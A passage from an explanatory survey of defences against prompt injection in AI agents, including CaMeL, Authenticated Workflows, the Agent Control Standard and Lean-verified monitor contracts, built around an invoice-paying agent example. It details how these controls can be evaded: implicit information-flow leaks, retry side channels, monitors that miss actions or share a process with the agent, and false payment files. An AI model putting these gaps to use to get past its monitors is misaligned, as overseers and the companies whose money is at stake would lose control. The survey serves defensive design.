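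CaMeL needs extra model calls too. Each extraction goes to the second model, and a program that fails goes back to the first model for another attempt. Nikolaou and colleagues add that CaMeL detects a forbidden call only when the program reaches it, after the company has paid for every earlier step.

### Leaks and later versions

CaMeL's labels can miss some flows of information. Garby and colleagues give an example that researchers first described in the 1970s. Suppose a program must not reveal whether the company's bank balance is above $500,000, and it starts with two public flags, A and B, both true. If the balance is above $500,000, the program sets A to false, and CaMeL marks A as secret. If A is still true, the program sets B to false. With a high balance, that step doesn't run, so B stays true and CaMeL never marks it. If the program then sends an email only when B is true, the recipient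 learns that the balance is high.

The other leak comes from the retry loop outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question. This leaks little in a single run, but 20 answers are enough to determine a balance below a million dollars to the nearest dollar.

An outsider who can only send emails would struggle to exploit either leak, because the model that writes the program never reads the emails. The leaks are more serious if the user is hostile or the privileged model is compromised. To address them, Garby and colleagues propose a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof that labels follow every value. A program can treat an untrusted value as trusted only through an explicit statement, called an endorsement, so a reviewer can find every exception.

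CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time. CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the whole program before any tool runs, so a company can require that every payment comes after an approval, or that the agent eventually closes every query it opens. If the program has no approval step, the checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model can try to repair the program. The checker assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

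*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to groups of agents and restricts what they may pass to each other. It also notes that every tool needs a description of the format it returns, because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's reply before seeing one. The paper calls this a modest, one-time addition. That is fair for a company's own tools, but an outside service may change its format without notice.

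### Authenticated Workflows step by step

CaMeL relies on its interpreter to make every call. A company with several agents, frameworks and outside services may have no single program in that position. In the design by Rajagopalan and Rao, each receiving component checks requests for itself:

1. **Registration.** Every agent and every tool receives an identifier and a pair of cryptographic keys. A registry keeps the public keys.
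2. **Invocation.** The caller signs its request. The signature covers the operation, its arguments, the identifier of the policy that applies, and the session with its sequence number.
3. **Verification.** An enforcement point at the receiver checks the signature, then checks that nobody has substituted another policy, then evaluates the policy itself.
4. **Attestation.** The receiver signs the result, along with a statement that the operation is complete. The caller verifies this signature before using the result.

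Attestations are signed statements that enforce the sequence of steps. The invoice agent's payment tool can require two, one that the order matched and one that the manager approved. An attacker who marks the order check as finished in a saved checkpoint gains nothing, because the payment tool checks for the signed statement. But the paper's sample policies name only the completed step. A company should also tie each statement to an invoice, amount and bank account, because otherwise an approval for one payment might authorize another in the same session.

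The session record is a chain of hashes, like the chain of tags in the section on LangGraph, but the hashes use no secret key. Anyone who can rewrite the whole record can therefore recompute the chain. So the protection has to come from the signatures and, as with the tags, from a separate record of the latest step.

Policies from different levels of the organisation combine, and the strictest limit applies. If the company allows payments up to $10,000, the finance department up to $5,000 and the payments tool up to $7,000, the agent can pay at most $5,000. But a missing policy adds no restriction, so if nobody has written the finance department's policy, the limit rises to $7,000 without any error message.

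### Trust assumptions and tests

The paper's security proofs depend on three assumptions: attackers can't break the cryptography; the central services that hold keys, policies and logs are trustworthy; and the enforcement points run correctly and the agent can't bypass them.

The last assumption is the most doubtful because, by default, the enforcement point runs in the same process as the agent. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticise current governance tools for sharing a process with the agents they control, and instead propose a separate operating-system layer that they developed. Rajagopalan and Rao exclude attacks that corrupt the process's memory, but say that a remote service would still verify each request. This is a good answer for the invoice agent's payments if the payments service has its own enforcement point, but it doesn't help with files on the agent's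 own machine.

The paper reports that the system stopped every attack in 174 test cases and blocked nothing legitimate. The cases are 11 attack patterns in 18 variants, repeated across frameworks and settings, so they are much less varied than 174 separate attacks. Rajagopalan and Rao wrote the tests, the policies and the system. They also measured the timings themselves, reporting about 0.2 milliseconds for the cryptography and under one millisecond for a full check on a local tool, which is plausible for standard signatures. An optional check by a language model adds 150 to 500 milliseconds.

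They also emulated two published attacks, one on OpenAI's Atlas browser and the other on GitHub's MCP server. In their version of the GitHub attack, the agent tries to steal credentials with file tools, and a policy on file names blocks it. But the leak Invariant Labs demonstrated used only GitHub's own tools, with a token that permitted each call. To stop it, a company would need a policy that bars an agent from private repositories while it works on public issues. The system could enforce that policy, but the test doesn't show that a company would have written it.

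File names are a weak basis for a policy. One example in the paper denies access to paths containing the word "credential". A rule like this would probably not have stopped the coding assistant described in an earlier section, which read a project configuration file in ten sessions.

### The Agent Control Standard

Enforcement outside the model needs a place in the harness where other software can stop a call. Many frameworks offer one, but in different ways. The Agent Control Standard, which became public on 27 May 2026, defines common hooks, where the harness pauses and sends details of the next action to a separate component called a Guardian Agent. The hooks cover events such as receiving input, calling a tool, storing a memory and starting another agent. The launch announcement lists three possible verdicts: allow, deny or modify. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel,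 2026) lists two more, ask and defer.

The standard has two other parts. One specifies how to log an agent's decisions in formats that security teams already use. The other defines a live inventory of the agent's models, tools, servers and memory stores.

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page states that the aim is policies a company can carry from one framework to another. The standard doesn't supply those policies, and it leaves open how good the Guardian Agent is. A guardian with a fixed rule against paying unknown accounts will refuse such a payment every time, while one that relies on a language model may be vulnerable to the same tricks as the agent.

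The standard is still young. The May release was version 0.1.0, with a small mandatory core. Fogel, whose employer Pillar Security is a founding contributor, writes that data-lineage tracking and signatures are optional for companies. These are the features closest to CaMeL and Authenticated Workflows, so a product can comply with the standard without having either. Work on agent identity and coding agents was unfinished at the launch. Staff of the security vendor Zenity coordinated the project until 2 September, when OWASP announced the project's donation, which should make it less dependent on one company. Microsoft's separate Agent Control Specification has the same initials and a similar purpose.

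### What a machine-checked guarantee covers

A hook or enforcement point can only be as good as its rules and coverage. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) makes this precise with contracts designed for agents that test websites for weaknesses. These agents must attack only the client's systems. A monitor allows an action only if the target is in scope, the contract allows this kind of action, no rule forbids it, it stays within budget, and any declared disclosure goes to a permitted destination.

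The budget condition counts everything the agent has already done. If *e* is the next action, *e*₁ to *eₙ* are the earlier ones and *B* is the limit, the monitor requires

cost(*e*) + cost(*e*₁) + … + cost(*eₙ*) ≤ *B*.

Suppose the invoice agent has an allowance of $40,000 and has spent $33,000. A payment of $7,500 would bring the total to $40,500, so the monitor blocks it. Splitting the payment in two wouldn't get the full amount through, because the monitor checks the running total.

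The main theorem states that the actions a monitor lets through always satisfy the contract, whatever the model proposes. This holds because an empty record satisfies the contract, and each step adds either nothing or an action that passed all five conditions. David and colleagues checked this and their other core results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the model, which may be hijacked or deliberately hostile. It does assume that every relevant action reaches the monitor before it happens, and that the monitor receives a correct description of it. Lean can't check whether either assumption holds for a company's real systems. For example, if the invoice agent can also renew a subscription through a web browser, and the monitor receives only calls to the payments API, the theorem doesn't cover the renewal.

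The description of an action can also omit a detail that a rule needs. In the paper's model of web requests, an action has a destination and a method but no path, so a contract can't allow a site's list of users while forbidding its administration page. Similarly, if a company's description of a payment includes the amount and the account but no invoice number, the monitor can't detect a second payment of the same invoice.

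David and colleagues list other exclusions, including badly written policies, information hidden in permitted messages and signals sent through timing. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent gets anything done, since a monitor that refused every action would satisfy it. The paper includes no working system or measurements, so it can't show how many legitimate tasks a contract would block.

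### The work of writing policies

All of these designs depend on someone writing good rules. Rajagopalan and Rao argue that their policies reduce this work because teams inherit rules from departments and departments from the company. They claim that the number of policies grows with the number of tools plus the logarithm of the number of users. With 50 tools and 1,000 users, a separate rule for each pair would mean 50,000 rules, while a hierarchy that divides users into groups of ten at each level would need about 50 + 3 = 53 policies.

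That figure is too low if each group needs its own policy, because the logarithm gives the number of levels in the organisation, and a level can contain many groups. With 100 teams, ten departments and one company, this example could need up to 161 policies. That is still far fewer than 50,000, and many teams may need no rules of their own. But the number of policies doesn't measure how hard it is to decide what an invoice agent should be allowed to do.

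A language model can write the rules instead. Progent, a defence that *CapLite* (2026) reproduces for comparison, generates a policy from the user's request, checks each call against it, and updates the policy after every successful call. This saves work and can produce much narrower rules than a person would write for a whole department. But the generated policy may be wrong, and if the model that updates it reads what the tools return, an attacker can try to influence the rules as well as the agent. Progent's configuration also includes certain read-only tools that are always allowed. In the invoice agent's case, this could let a hijacked model read the other suppliers' contracts.

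Nikolaou and colleagues use a model to translate written requirements into formal rules, then have ordinary software reject any rule that is malformed or names a tool that doesn't exist. This check can't detect a well-formed rule that doesn't match the requirement. For payments, a person should probably write the few rules that limit how much money can leave and where it can go, and a model could propose stricter rules within those limits. A mistake by the model would then block a task or allow too much within the limits, but could not loosen them.

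### Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL's program can branch on what an email contains, but only in ways that the privileged model wrote into it beforehand. If a supplier writes that an invoice replaces two earlier ones and asks the company to apply a credit, a program written to pay one invoice has no step for handling the request. An ordinary agent would read the message and adapt, but attackers exploit this same ability.

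CaMeL can't fully separate instructions from untrusted data when the task itself is to follow instructions in a file. Three of the AgentDojo banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on it, for example by making a payment it describes. In two runs of CaMeL without policies, the privileged model handled a request to follow a file's instructions by writing a program with a branch for every tool. The file's contents could then determine which tool was called, and attackers who controlled the file succeeded. The program followed CaMeL's rules but removed most of the protection they were meant to provide.

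Garby and colleagues' endorsement mechanism makes such tasks possible by letting the program accept chosen values from the file. Randori completed noticeably fewer tasks without it. With it, two of 423 attacks on the harder combinations succeeded. Asking the user to confirm the value would be another kind of endorsement. That suits unusual cases such as the credit, but it works less well for tasks that come up 200 times a week, because people stop reading the requests.

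The program can also let untrusted text determine which option it picks from a short list. The quarantined model could classify each supplier's email as an invoice, a query or something else, and the program would have a fixed step for each. A hostile supplier could then trigger the wrong step but could not add a new one. FIDES, a related design, has an option that accepts yes-or-no values and choices from short lists because they can carry little information. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell in a given run whether such a value is harmless or a leak. This is a serious concern when the data is secret, but less so when the program is sorting a supplier's own email.

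### False content in permitted calls

Both successful attacks on Randori used the same task. The user asked the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. The agent did what the user asked, using the file the user named. The CaMeL paper also reports this attack as a success and puts it outside CaMeL's threat model. Signatures wouldn't help either, because the agent would produce a valid signature for the false payment, as it would for a real one.

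Garby and colleagues note that four systems failed on the same few cases, and take this as the limit of defences that track where data came from. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because some of those failures came from a travel task in which the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack. But the argument holds without this evidence. A label can show that a bank account came from the supplier's file, but software that checks only the label can't determine whether the file is trustworthy.

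The usual remedy is a second source that the attacker can't edit, such as the purchase order and the supplier's record in the five-step program. A recommendation about office chairs often has no second source, and a supplier's empty praise can affect the ranking without the agent making any forbidden call. But if the agent's report labeled each claim with its source, the manager would see that the only evidence for "best value on the market" was the supplier's own quote.
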